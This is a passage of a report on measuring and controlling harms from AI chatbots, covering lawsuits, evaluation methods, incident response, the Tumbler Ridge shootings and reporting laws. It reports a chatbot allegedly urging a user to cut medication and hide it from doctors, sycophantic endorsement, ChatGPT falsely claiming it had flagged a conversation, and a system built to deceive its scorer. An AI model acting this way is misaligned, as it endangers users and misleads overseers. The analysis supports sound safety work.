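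Break reminders and referrals work only if users act on them, and a user can dismiss a reminder and keep chatting. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Straight Arrow that chatbots should offer more natural ways to end a conversation, instead of proposing more help at every turn. A company could test this by comparing how often users end late-night sessions, and how they feel the next day, with and without the change. For referrals, it could ask users later, with their consent, whether they had spoken to anyone.

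### The Raine and Wan lawsuits

Families have taken some of the most serious cases to court, where the two sides disagree about the cause. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Sen reports in *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* that they allege ChatGPT in effect endorsed his thoughts and did not respond properly as the conversation moved towards self-harm. The parents therefore place a cause in the chatbot's answers, at Level 1, while OpenAI denies responsibility.

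The second case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy and died of its complications in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. According to a *New York Times* report that Sen summarises, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication, hide the plan from her doctors and dismiss symptoms that could have been serious. In their account, bad answers at Level 1 led to a dangerous decision at Level 3 and her death at Level 4.

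OpenAI called the case "heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. It argued that newer models are better at recognising when somebody needs urgent attention. That is relevant to whether the problem persists, but it doesn't settle whether the older version contributed to her death. OpenAI also maintains that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional medical care. This argument places some responsibility on the user, but how persuasive it is depends on what ChatGPT told her about her doctors, which is part of what her parents dispute.

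The *Science* and *Nature* studies make it more plausible that an agreeable chatbot could strengthen a bad decision, but they are not enough to decide either case. An average effect on 2,405 people in ordinary disputes does not show what influenced one person. Sen likewise notes that neither study proves that sycophancy caused Wan's death.

The allegations in the Wan case also suggest a possible gap in OpenAI's measurements. The three categories OpenAI used in October 2025 were psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. Somebody who calmly plans to take less epilepsy medicine, with no wish to die, might fit none of them. The safety summaries of May 2026 might not help either, because they cover only self-harm and harm to others. If the allegations are accurate, a detector could work as designed and still miss such a conversation.

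An investigator would need the full conversations, the exact version of ChatGPT and the medical records. Engineers could test OpenAI's claim of improvement by replaying Wan's messages to that version and to a newer one. Replays would not show whether she would have reduced her medication anyway. Better evidence of that would be what she had written, or told her doctors, family and friends, before she first raised the idea with ChatGPT.

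## 2026: choosing a control and checking that it worked

OpenAI showed that retraining improved ChatGPT's answers in emotional conversations, but did not show that users became safer. Smaller teams have the same problem, since they can change a chatbot in an afternoon and then wait months to learn whether the change helped anyone. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* of April 2026 gives them a routine for choosing and testing changes.

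### The playbook's minimum checks and its loop

The Agency Fund, the Center for Global Development and IDinsight published the playbook. Its contributors include economists, engineers and people who run such products, among them Robert Korom of Penda Health, whose clinics tested AI Consult, and Vineet Singh of Digital Green, which built FarmerChat. The Center for Global Development's policy brief lists the minimum a team should do at each level.

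| Level | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|
| 1. Outputs | Two or three qualities to score, including safety; a pass mark for each; a golden dataset of at least 30 to 50 varied user inputs; expert review of the answers |
| 2. Use | Automatic records of what users do; the share who use the product once and the share who return; talks with users; an A/B test of proposed improvements |
| 3. Thoughts, feelings and behaviour | The change in users that matters most to the team's decisions; one early sign of harm; a usage measure paired with a short survey; a small check against events outside the product |
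| 4. Real-world outcomes | A comparison with people who lack the product; enough people to detect an effect, including in important subgroups; one frozen version or a few labelled ones; records of cost |

A golden dataset pairs realistic inputs with expert-approved answers. The Agency Fund (2025) advises against having a language model draft those answers for experts to verify, because correcting an answer is harder than writing one.

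The same earlier version of the playbook describes a loop with four parts. A team starts with a user funnel, which divides a person's path into stages: joining, setting up the product, using it, continuing to use it, changing in some way and benefiting. Each stage has a measure and a target. The team then builds a data pipeline that collects chat logs, surveys and other records, converts them to a common format and stores them together. When a stage misses its target, the team writes down competing explanations and runs an experiment to distinguish between them. It then changes the product based on the result and checks the funnel again.

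The data pipeline is easy to neglect. If the invented pregnancy chatbot records women by phone number and the hospital register lists them by name, the charity cannot tell whether a particular woman who got the warning went to the hospital. It has only separate percentages for different groups of women.

The brief has much less on controls. One short paragraph mentions false answers, dependency, and risks to users' safety and mental health, and says that builders have many mitigation strategies at all four levels. It doesn't name the strategies or explain how to choose among them.

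### FarmerChat

Digital Green's FarmerChat shows how a team works through the levels of evaluation and how much it can still be unsure of afterwards. The service advises about 1.6 million farmers in six countries and has logged 16 million interactions, according to a Center for Global Development account that Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote.

At Level 1, the team fine-tuned its model, training it further on the team's own material. In one test of crop advice, average recall (the share of correct responses that the model retrieved) rose from 0.26 to above 0.5, though it improved much less for some crops than for others. Even after fine-tuning, the model may have missed nearly half of what it should have found.

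At Level 2, removing lengthy registration requirements raised sign-up completion by 21%. Digital Green learned to change one thing at a time, because otherwise it could not tell which change had produced a result. The gain in sign-ups may not carry through to later stages, since farmers who would have abandoned a long form may also abandon the app sooner. A shorter form may also give the team less information for tailoring advice.

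Women make up only 35% of Digital Green's users, and each installation by a woman costs more to obtain. Interviews pointed to low trust in a male-dominated sector, so Digital Green redesigned the product to look more credible and relevant to women, which worked better than spending more. In this example of the loop, low use among women at Level 2 led to interviews at Level 3, which gave the team a reason to change the design.

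The usage figures also don't show whether farmers trust the service. The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator*, an account of eight nonprofits' first year of work on AI products, describes farmers who test FarmerChat with questions they already know the answers to. A rise in queries could therefore come from farmers who rely on the service or from those still checking it.

In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten users reported taking practical action on their farms because of FarmerChat's advice. The survey did not establish whether the action helped, and people who keep using a service are the most likely to follow its advice. Acting on incomplete advice could cost a farmer money. Digital Green is running randomised trials with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux to measure the effect on farmers. Results were not yet available when the Center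 for Global Development published its account.

### Where the pregnancy chatbot loses people

A funnel is more useful when the team puts a rate on each step. Suppose 1,000 women with danger signs write to the pregnancy chatbot, and it answers 95% of them correctly. Of the women who get a correct answer, 80% read it, 70% of those readers understand that it is urgent, and half of those who understand reach a clinic in time.

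| Step | Rate | Women remaining | Women lost | Overall success if this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 95% | 950 | 50 | 28.0% |
| Reads it | 80% | 760 | 190 | 33.3% |
| Understands the urgency | 70% | 532 | 228 | 38.0% |
| Reaches a clinic | 50% | 266 | 266 | 53.2% |

Overall success is the product of the four rates, 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 26.6%. Improving one step multiplies the total by that step's new rate divided by its old one. A model that never made a mistake would therefore raise success only to 28%, helping 14 more women in every 1,000. Raising understanding from 70% to 90% would give 34.2%, and raising clinic access from 50% to 70% would give 37.2%.

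These figures show where the loss occurred but not why. The 228 women who read the warning and did not see it as urgent may have read English poorly, taken "urgent" to mean "this week" or distrusted a machine. The charity can narrow down the cause by comparing groups. If a third of the readers know only Hindi, and understanding is 50% among them and 80% among everyone else, language is a likely cause. If understanding is 70% in both groups, the charity should look first at the wording or at trust.

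The forecast for an improved step also assumes that the women it helps are like those who already get through, which may not be true. With better wording, 152 more readers would understand the danger, and at the current rate half of them would reach a clinic. But if they live further away and only 30% reach one, overall success would rise to 31.2% instead of 34.2%. In that case, the charity would gain more from better wording if it also improved transport.

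The funnel also leaves out women with danger signs who never write to the chatbot, and the many women without danger signs who do. A more alarming warning could raise every rate in the table while sending hundreds of healthy women on a four-hour journey.

### Criteria for choosing a control

The charity can use the funnel to help estimate how much of the failure a control could prevent (its causal reach). It also has to consider how soon the control would work, whether staff could reverse it, how many of the affected women it would cover, what it might worsen at other levels and who has the power to apply it.

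| Control | Causal reach, per 1,000 women | Speed | Reversibility | Coverage | Possible side effects | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | At most 14 more reach a clinic | Days, plus testing | Easy if the old model remains available | All users | Changes in tone, length or language | Engineers |
| Plain warning in the user's language | 76 more if understanding reaches 90% | Days | Easy | Speakers of the languages chosen | More needless journeys if the wording is too frightening | Engineers, translators and doctors |
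| Nurse's phone call after a warning | Unread or misunderstood warnings; some transport problems | Weeks | Moderate | Women whom the chatbot warns and who answer the phone | Less time for other patients | The charity's managers |
| Paid transport | 106 more if clinic access reaches 70% | Months | Hard once families rely on it | Villages that drivers can reach | Crowding at the clinic | The charity, drivers, the clinic and a funder |

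Transport has the greatest estimated reach in the table, but the charity should probably start by rewriting the warning. If rides cost $10 each and every woman who understands the warning takes one, the charity would pay $5,320 per 1,000 women, or $50 for each additional woman who reaches a clinic. Rewriting the warning might cost $1,000 once, or about $13 for each additional woman among the first 1,000, and less after that. The charity could rewrite the warning this week and use the results to ask a funder to pay for rides.

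A temporary control can also reduce harm while staff work on a better one. The charity could ask one of its nurses to phone the women it warns until the new text is ready, even if she cannot do so permanently.

The right control may act at a different level from the failure, like the instructions that stopped the Turkish tutoring chatbot from giving full solutions. It may also lie outside the AI system. Jacaranda Health, which runs the PROMPTS service in Kenya, built a voice line that answers pregnant women's questions in Swahili. Jacaranda cut the word error rate from 89% to 15%, and replies now take about two minutes on average. According to The Agency Fund, a major part of that delay comes from the telecom operator, so a faster model could reduce only the rest.

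A change can have side effects on measures the team was not trying to change. Reach Digital Health used AI to personalise survey questions for mothers on MomConnect, South Africa's national maternal health messaging service. Fewer mothers responded to these questions than to a fixed questionnaire sent by text message, but mothers sent up to 42% more messages of their own. The change failed as a way to collect survey data, but it may be a success if Reach wants mothers to ask for help.

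Some useful controls add little expense because teams already want them for other reasons. In its reflections on the safety session at the December 2025 experts' meeting, the civic technology group Tattle describes three controls in the more mature chatbots: a limit on conversation length, a second model that reviews answers, and software that records inputs and outputs. Teams adopted the limit and the reviewer largely to hold down costs and keep the chatbot on its subject. The limit also helps with safety because safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. In the pregnancy case, though, the limit could do harm by ending the conversation before a woman mentioned her blurred vision.

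### Combining controls

Since every control misses something, the charity will want more than one. Suppose its triage software misses 10% of emergencies and a nurse who reviews each day's conversations misses 20%. Together they miss 2% if their misses are independent, but up to 10% if they overlook the same women.

The charity cannot work out where it falls in that range from the separate miss rates. To find out, it should test the nurse on emergencies that the software has already missed. If she catches only 40 out of 100, the pair misses 6% of all emergencies, even though she catches 80% when tested on a typical mixture.

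Controls tend to miss the same cases when they rely on the same information. If the software and the nurse both read an English translation in which "blurred vision" has become "tired eyes", both may miss the symptom. A nurse who reads the original Hindi is a better second control, even if she is slightly less accurate overall. A second model reviewing the answers may also overlook the same things as the first if both come from the same supplier.

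Combining controls also increases false alarms when either one can trigger a warning. Two controls that each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary questions will together flag between 5% and 10%. The nurse may then have to make so many needless calls that she reaches real emergencies late.

### Checking the fix before and after release

Suppose the charity has rewritten its warning, tried it on 50 test messages and seen no failures. This is limited evidence that the rewrite worked, because if the true failure rate were 5.8%, the charity would still see no failures in 50 tests about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, which is 6% for 50 tests and 10% for 30. The playbook's minimum dataset can therefore reveal a common fault, but the charity would need about 300 clean tests to be reasonably confident that the failure rate was below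 1%.

Even 300 tests would support that conclusion only if they resembled a random sample of real messages. Running one message 50 times is not the same as testing 50 different messages. If engineers adjust the chatbot until it passes a particular set of messages, it may still do poorly on new ones, so they should hold some messages back for the final test.

The charity should also rerun the tests that the chatbot passed before. A reader commented on The Agency Fund's launch post that changing a prompt to solve a problem further along can introduce new faults in the outputs. Component tests then help engineers find what they broke.

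After release, the charity needs to record exactly which software each woman used by labelling every conversation with the model, the instructions and the retrieved data. Without these labels, a month's average may combine results from one harmful version and two helpful ones, and describe none of them accurately. Labels will not reveal a supplier's unannounced changes to the model, so engineers should also regularly replay a fixed set of messages and compare the answers.

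Version labels cannot separate the effect of the new warning from that of everything else that changed in the same month. Suppose timely arrivals rise from 27% to 36%, but the district has also bought a second ambulance. A holdout group of randomly chosen women who still receive the old version would isolate the warning's effect. If timely arrivals in that group rise to 33%, the new warning accounts for about three of the nine points.

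A holdout group is hard to justify when the old version is known to be dangerous. The charity should not leave some women with a warning they cannot read in order to measure the benefit of translating it. When it cannot release a change everywhere at once because it has to train nurses district by district, it can choose the order at random and compare the districts that have the change with those still waiting.

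Guardrail metrics measure possible harms that must not get worse. For the new warning, the charity might track needless journeys among women without danger signs. Suppose 10 of 200 such women made a needless journey under the old warning and 14 of 200 did under the new one. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are compatible with anything from about three fewer needless journeys per 100 women to seven more. Failing to find a clear increase is therefore not good evidence that there wasn't one. The charity should decide beforehand how large an increase it would accept, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

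### Predicting outcomes that take too long to measure

Detecting a change in the final outcome may require more data than the charity can get. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in timely arrivals from 26.6% to 34.2% at the usual statistical threshold, it would need about 570 emergencies in each group. At 20 emergencies a month, that would take nearly five years. Detecting a rise in understanding from 70% to 90% would require only about 60 readers in each group, which the charity could reach in eight months.

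Understanding is a proxy here, so the charity needs to know how well it predicts arrivals. Since no single measure does this reliably, the playbook's brief suggests combining several from Levels 2 and 3 into a surrogate index. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one from two datasets. An experiment shows how a change affects the proxies, and older records show how the proxies relate to the outcome. The index is each person's predicted outcome, estimated from their proxies and background using the older records.

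In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies the change's effect on each proxy by that proxy's weight in the older records and adds the results. Say the charity's records suggest that understanding a warning raises the chance of a timely arrival by 40 percentage points, and that tapping the hospital's phone number adds 10. If a new warning raises the share of users who understand it by 20 points and the share who tap the number by 10, the predicted gain in timely arrivals is 0.20 × 40 + 0.10 × 10, or nine points.

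This works only if the change affects the outcome entirely through the measured proxies, an assumption called surrogacy. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise later earnings by improving skills that tests do not measure. An index of test scores would miss that benefit. An index can also miss a harm. If the new warning tells women to go to the district hospital instead of a nearby clinic, and the longer journey lowers timely arrivals by 12 points, the true effect is a loss of three points, but the index still predicts a gain of nine. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

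The older records can mislead too. Women who understand warnings may also have more money for transport, in which case the records would overstate how much understanding helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) identifies such unmeasured differences as a second reason surrogacy can fail, even when every effect passes through the proxies. The relationship between the proxies and the outcome must also be the same in both sets of data. Records from the dry season would give the wrong weights for months when floods close the road.

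Athey and colleagues point out that nobody can test surrogacy from those two sets of data alone, because neither includes the change, the proxies and the outcome together. They tested it on a job training programme in California that had nine years of results. They hid the long-term outcomes in one location and the records of who received training in three others, then tried to estimate the training's long-term effect. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits gave an estimate close to the true effect. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indices that have passed such checks. An index for a chatbot would probably need checking more often than one for job training, because each new version may affect users differently.

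Technology companies want to replace A/B tests with scores from stored test questions, which are faster to get. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a company can know whether to trust such a score only by comparing many past changes' effects on the score with their effects on users. Agreement between an automatic judge and human experts is not enough, because users may not respond to what the experts value.

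Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposes a rule for deciding whether to release a change, drop it or send it to an A/B test. In his example of a customer support chatbot, stored tests score whether replies resolve each problem correctly, and a good outcome means the customer isn't passed to a person and doesn't come back within seven days. With his figures and a 5% limit on the risk of a wrong decision, the rule would allow release without an A/B test only if the test score rose by at least about 3.8 percentage points. Roughly nine in ten changes would still need an A/B test, even though changes' true effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in their effects on customers.

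Random error can make a useful score look poor. In the same example, a company that compared its raw results would find that the score explained only 24% of the variation. Errors by an automatic judge are more dangerous. If the judge is less accurate on the new version's answers than on the old version's, it can make a harmful change look like an improvement, and more test questions would only make the company more confident in the wrong result.

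Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the website Upworthy and found that every one needed an A/B test. The result shows that a company can measure both the score and the outcome precisely and still find little connection between them. The changes did not involve chatbots, so the result doesn't show that chatbot scores are equally weak.

A score that predicts well today may stop doing so, and a company that no longer runs A/B tests on high-scoring changes will not notice. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of those changes to A/B tests anyway. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, similarly suggest checking cheap automatic scores against expensive, trusted judgements on a small sample. On 4,961 stored prompts, trusted judgements for 5% of them were enough to rank pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth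 of the cost. The check also caught a system designed to deceive the scorer. The charity could similarly phone a random 5% of the women it warns and ask whether they reached a clinic, though success on stored prompts does not guarantee that the method would work for hospital arrivals.

### What small teams can afford

A charity with one engineer and one nurse may reasonably object that it cannot do all this. Interviews with organisations that use AI in health, justice and public services support the objection, at least for large trials (Fuletra and You, 2026, *How AI evaluation works in practice*). Many of these organisations are small and struggle to run multi-year studies while still developing the product. Expert review was slow and expensive, but those working in medicine and law consistently described it as unavoidable.

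The eight nonprofits in The Agency Fund's programme still had difficulty, even though the fund's engineers worked alongside them. For languages such as Swahili and Hausa, they often relied on people to review small samples, and other teams could not easily reproduce those reviews. An organisation without help from such engineers would probably find even the minimum checks demanding.

The teams that Fuletra and You interviewed coped by starting with the risk that mattered most to them. RightWalk Foundation, which built an assistant for a government apprenticeship website, first asked whether people would use it and whether it helped them through the process. That order makes sense when a bad answer only wastes the user's time. A team building a pregnancy chatbot should first test whether it misses emergencies, even if nobody yet knows whether women will like it.

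Teams can also collect evidence from work they already do. Doctors at Intelehealth, a telemedicine nonprofit, reviewed most of the diagnoses and treatments that its AI tool suggested, and the organisation used how much they had to change as a sign of quality. It has since begun using language models trained on those reviews to do some of the judging. Measuring doctors' corrections adds little work, but a busy doctor may leave a mediocre suggestion unchanged, so fewer corrections could mean either a better tool or less careful checking.

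Tattle expects AI safety to develop like cybersecurity, where most teams adopt the practices that deal with 80% of the risk. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but a team has to judge the remaining 20% by the severity of failures as well as their number, because 80 wrong answers about diet may matter less than one missed case of pre-eclampsia.

Funders can remove part of the burden by matching their demands to a product's stage and not asking for an impact evaluation too early, as Abrol and colleagues recommend. The Center for Global Development also suggests shared tests for health and education, including tests of whether a product detects medical emergencies. Each team would then not have to write its own Level 1 tests, but the shared tests could not show whether women in a particular district understand a warning or have transport.

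Waiting for a trial also has a downside if the product stays in use in the meantime. IDinsight recommends an impact evaluation once the product is stable, then A/B tests of later changes, and a new evaluation when the users, the product or the alternatives have changed substantially. Adding the gains from each A/B test to the original estimate gives a rough running total, but the combined gain from two changes may be smaller than the sum of their separate gains. A small charity may have to delay its first evaluation until it can share a trial with similar organisations.

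In the meantime, the charity can label its versions, keep 50 test messages and phone the 20 or so women with danger signs who contact it each month, which is about one call per working day. The calls would help some women reach a clinic and show where others had difficulty, but the charity could no longer tell how many women would have arrived with the chatbot's warning alone.

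## 2026: who detects failures, who responds and what must be reported

A charity that phones 20 women a month will hear about many failures directly. If it had 20,000 users, it would depend on someone noticing and reporting problems. Much of the evidence would also be outside the charity, in the model supplier's logs, the messages on women's phones and the hospital's register.

### The response cycle

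Engineers who run large online services already have a routine for failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages at Microsoft. A monitor or a person detects a problem, a team takes charge of it, and engineers look for the cause while trying to limit the effect on customers. These stages are enough for most outages, but when a chatbot may have hurt somebody, people also have to preserve the records, notify those affected and check that the failure has not returned.

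Suppose a midwife tells the charity that a woman with a severe headache came to hospital two days late because the pregnancy chatbot had told her to rest. In the table, the developer is the company that trained the model and the operator is the charity, which runs the chatbot.

| Step | What happens | Who acts | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The midwife reports the late arrival | The woman, her family or hospital staff | Any view of the software; they may not suspect the chatbot |
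| Triage | The charity gives the report top priority | Operator | Knowledge of whether other products make the same error |
| Containment | A nurse answers all messages about headaches | Operator | Power to change the model |
| Preservation | The charity copies the conversation, instructions, retrieved pages and version labels | Operator and developer; the woman can keep screenshots | The operator lacks the developer's server logs; the developer may lack the charity's search records |
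| Tracing | Engineers rerun the suspect steps | Operator, then the developer if the model seems at fault | Evidence of what the woman understood |
| Correction | Engineers repair the search | Whoever controls the faulty part | The operator cannot retrain the model; the developer cannot edit the charity's pages |
| Notification | The charity warns other women who got the same answer, and tells the developer | Operator; sometimes both must tell a regulator | The developer may not know who the users are |
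| Check for recurrence | The charity replays the message after each update and asks the hospital about new cases | Operator; the developer checks its other customers | The operator may not know when the model has changed |

The steps can overlap. Copying the records takes minutes and should come before any rollback that might overwrite them. The nurse should take over the headache messages without waiting for anyone to find the cause. The charity should set the priority by the worst plausible harm, whether it is still happening and how many people are exposed, so one missed case of pre-eclampsia comes before 200 complaints about slow replies.

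Tracing is often weakest between the operator and the developer. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found that six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways to track their models' outputs in other companies' products. The others may do more than they publish. Still, a small operator would be wise to agree in advance whom to contact at the developer, how long the developer keeps its logs and whether it will announce changes to the model.

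### Incidents in Microsoft's cloud services

Chen and colleagues' study is the best available evidence on how engineers handle such failures at scale. It covers hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, including those in the service that supplies OpenAI's models to other businesses. The exact number is confidential under company policy. The researchers compared these incidents with the same number from other cloud services.

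| Measure | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

People therefore found many problems that automatic monitors had not reported, and raised fewer false alarms. The 38.3% includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so it does not measure user complaints alone. It also excludes failures that nobody reported. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and monitoring may have improved since early 2024.

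Containing an AI incident took 72% longer on average. One reason is that reports from people went to the wrong team first more often than reports from monitors did (14.3% against 9.3%). Misrouting cannot be the whole explanation, because AI incidents took longer whether a person or a monitor had found them. Chen and colleagues also say that AI incidents are hard to diagnose. A gibberish answer, for instance, could come from a worn-out processor, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's mistake.

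The researchers studied causes only for severe incidents with a detailed explanation on file. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2%, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, customers' use of the service for 14.1% and operators' errors for 12.7%. Only 14.5% of these incidents showed up as bad answers or faulty content filters, and the rest as slow, unavailable or undeployable services. A monitor that counts errors and delays would not detect a polite but dangerous reply to a pregnant woman.

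Engineers fixed code in only 7.6% of the severe incidents. Even if every one of those fixes dealt with a code bug, about two-thirds of the incidents caused by bugs must have ended some other way, such as through a rollback. Quick containment is sensible, but the bug may remain after the ticket is closed, so a team needs a separate deadline for the permanent fix. In 19.7% of the incidents, the service recovered by itself. In another 10%, customers or partners had to make the fix. For example, engineers sometimes had to advise customers to rewrite their prompts.

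### What users notice and report

Public complaints reveal some failures that monitors miss. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), Li, Ma and colleagues collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. A language model sorted the problems users described into seven categories from NIST's risk framework. On average, 61.3% of a chatbot's reported problems concerned validity and reliability, such as false facts and inconsistent answers. Threats to safety, including emotional overreliance and dangerous advice, made up 6.39% of all reports.

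These shares reflect what Reddit users write about, so they miss errors that users did not notice. The shares for small categories are also uncertain, because the language model matched the researchers' hand labels on only 87% of 200 entries. An operator would learn more from reading the complaints than from counting them. For example, one user with ADHD described conversations that no error monitor would flag, in which chatbots never questioned the user's belief that they could not do something and only worked around it.

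The person affected may also be unable to raise the alarm. An Observer investigation describes a man, Jim, who suspected a chatbot was making him ill but could not make his family or doctors understand. In April 2025 he damaged a neighbour's property and called the police to force a medical assessment. His doctors now believe that long chatbot use caused a psychotic episode, but it took months for anyone to make the connection.

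*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a rush of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The emails sounded enthusiastic, so a complaints desk might have filed them as praise. They arrived before the flattering GPT-4o update of 24 April, so that update cannot have caused them, and rolling it back would not necessarily have removed the cause.

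Chatbots can falsely claim to have reported a failure. According to an analysis by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, described in Fortune (2025), ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told a user named Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI for reinforcing delusions. A user who believes such a claim has no reason to look for a real way to report the problem. A report button outside the conversation that gives users a receipt would make the false claim easier to detect.

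Researchers at Binghamton University argue that when AI health advice causes harm, there is no record outside the platform, no channel for reporting it and no way for independent researchers to measure the consequences (quoted in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). The first two claims are too broad, since users can save their conversations and some companies and public databases accept reports. The third is closer to the truth, because outsiders do not know how many people received similar advice.

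In a lawsuit that CBS News covered, David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT supported his decision to stop taking a mood stabiliser, and that its encouragement contributed to his detention in a mental health facility. He also acknowledges in his complaint that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders. An investigator would need the whole chat history, not just a few saved messages, to weigh the two kinds of advice against each other.

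### The Tumbler Ridge shootings

Sometimes a company detects a danger itself, and the failure comes later in the cycle. On 10 February 2026, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people at her home and a school, and then herself. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of her use of ChatGPT, based on material from her chat history and several other sources.

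In June 2025, OpenAI closed an account on which the shooter had discussed scenarios involving gun violence. Some worried employees urged the company to alert the authorities, but it decided not to. She went on using ChatGPT through a second account. Between June and February, she repeatedly discussed building and using firearms, and also asked about explosives, methods of suicide and mass shootings. In September, ChatGPT praised a photograph of a large-capacity ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed. OpenAI said it found the second account only after she was identified as the shooter.

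The signal therefore came about eight months before the shootings. At triage, OpenAI judged that it did not justify calling the police. Closing the account contained the problem only there, and no check for recurrence found the second account. Missing the second account may have mattered as much as the June decision, because the later conversations could have given OpenAI reason to reconsider.

Nobody can tell from this record whether a report would have prevented the deaths. That depends on what the police already knew and what they could lawfully have done with a report of violent conversations. The case also doesn't show that companies should report everyone a detector flags, since most flags for rare dangers are false. But OpenAI could have done more than close the account, even without reporting the user to the police. It could have set a date to review its decision or watched for a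 new account opened by the same person. Watching for new accounts reduces privacy, because the company must keep identifying information about people it has removed.

The victims' families, who had the most at stake, could not see the conversations or appeal against the decision made in June. They and the public learned of the closed account from *The Wall Street Journal* 11 days after the shootings. According to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), OpenAI faced 30 new lawsuits in September 2026 over its alleged role in the shootings, bringing the consumer harm cases against it to more than 50.

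### What companies must report

Definitions of an AI incident vary. The OECD counts events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm as hazards. The public AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. Recent laws define incidents more narrowly, and Sidhu and colleagues set out the main terms of these laws.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
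|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after somebody steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
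| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as in California | Not compared here |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a frontier model is one of the most advanced models. An early version of New York's law set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article on the law.

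The European duty applies to high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on the product's purpose. A health chatbot that sorts emergencies might qualify, while an airline's customer service assistant probably would not. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 will probably have little effect on chatbots before those dates.

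The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models. Its third draft called for developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and carry out a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not said how to do the analysis or what information to use. Investigators stop at different causes for different reasons, so two companies could both comply with such a rule and produce reports that nobody could compare.

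The European Commission's template covers when an incident started and ended but defines neither, so the dates on a report can be unclear. For Tumbler Ridge, the start could be the violent conversations of June 2025 or the shootings of February 2026. The template also covers effects on users, whereas the OECD's framework includes other groups too. A form limited to harmed users could leave out the people killed in Tumbler Ridge, who were harmed by a user.

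### Failures below every threshold

The table applies these definitions to failures described earlier and shows how much they leave out. It is based on a plain reading of the definitions, which a court or regulator might not share, and assumes that each law applies to the company and country involved.

| Failure | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California or New York? |
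|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's wrong refund rule | No, the loss was small | No |
| A maths chatbot that lowers exam scores | Probably not | No |
| Weeks of degraded answers from Claude | Only if somebody came to serious harm | No |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |
| The pregnancy chatbot misses an emergency and a nurse catches it | No | No |
| The pregnancy chatbot misses an emergency and the woman dies | Yes, if the product is high-risk | No |
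| Violent conversations before anybody is hurt | No | No |

The last row matters most for prevention. Even if all three laws had applied to OpenAI in June 2025, none would have required it to tell anyone about the account it closed. California's 24-hour rule would not have applied because it covers only events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident. A duty to warn about a dangerous person would have to come from other law or from the company's own policy.

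Small harms can also add up without any of them reaching a threshold. If a chatbot gives 50,000 customers a wrong answer that costs each $20, the total loss is $1 million, but no customer has suffered serious harm. Some researchers therefore want companies to report every incident and near miss. Aviation and healthcare already collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

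Near misses are valuable because they outnumber cases of harm. Suppose the charity's nurse catches nine of every ten emergencies that the chatbot misses, and the tenth ends in serious harm. A rule that covers only harm would produce one report, while a rule that included near misses would produce ten, all revealing the same fault. But a regulator that had to read every odd answer from every chatbot would soon miss the important ones. A workable compromise would be for operators to log near misses themselves and send regulators regular counts by failure mode, with full reports only for the most dangerous.

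### Keeping records without keeping everything

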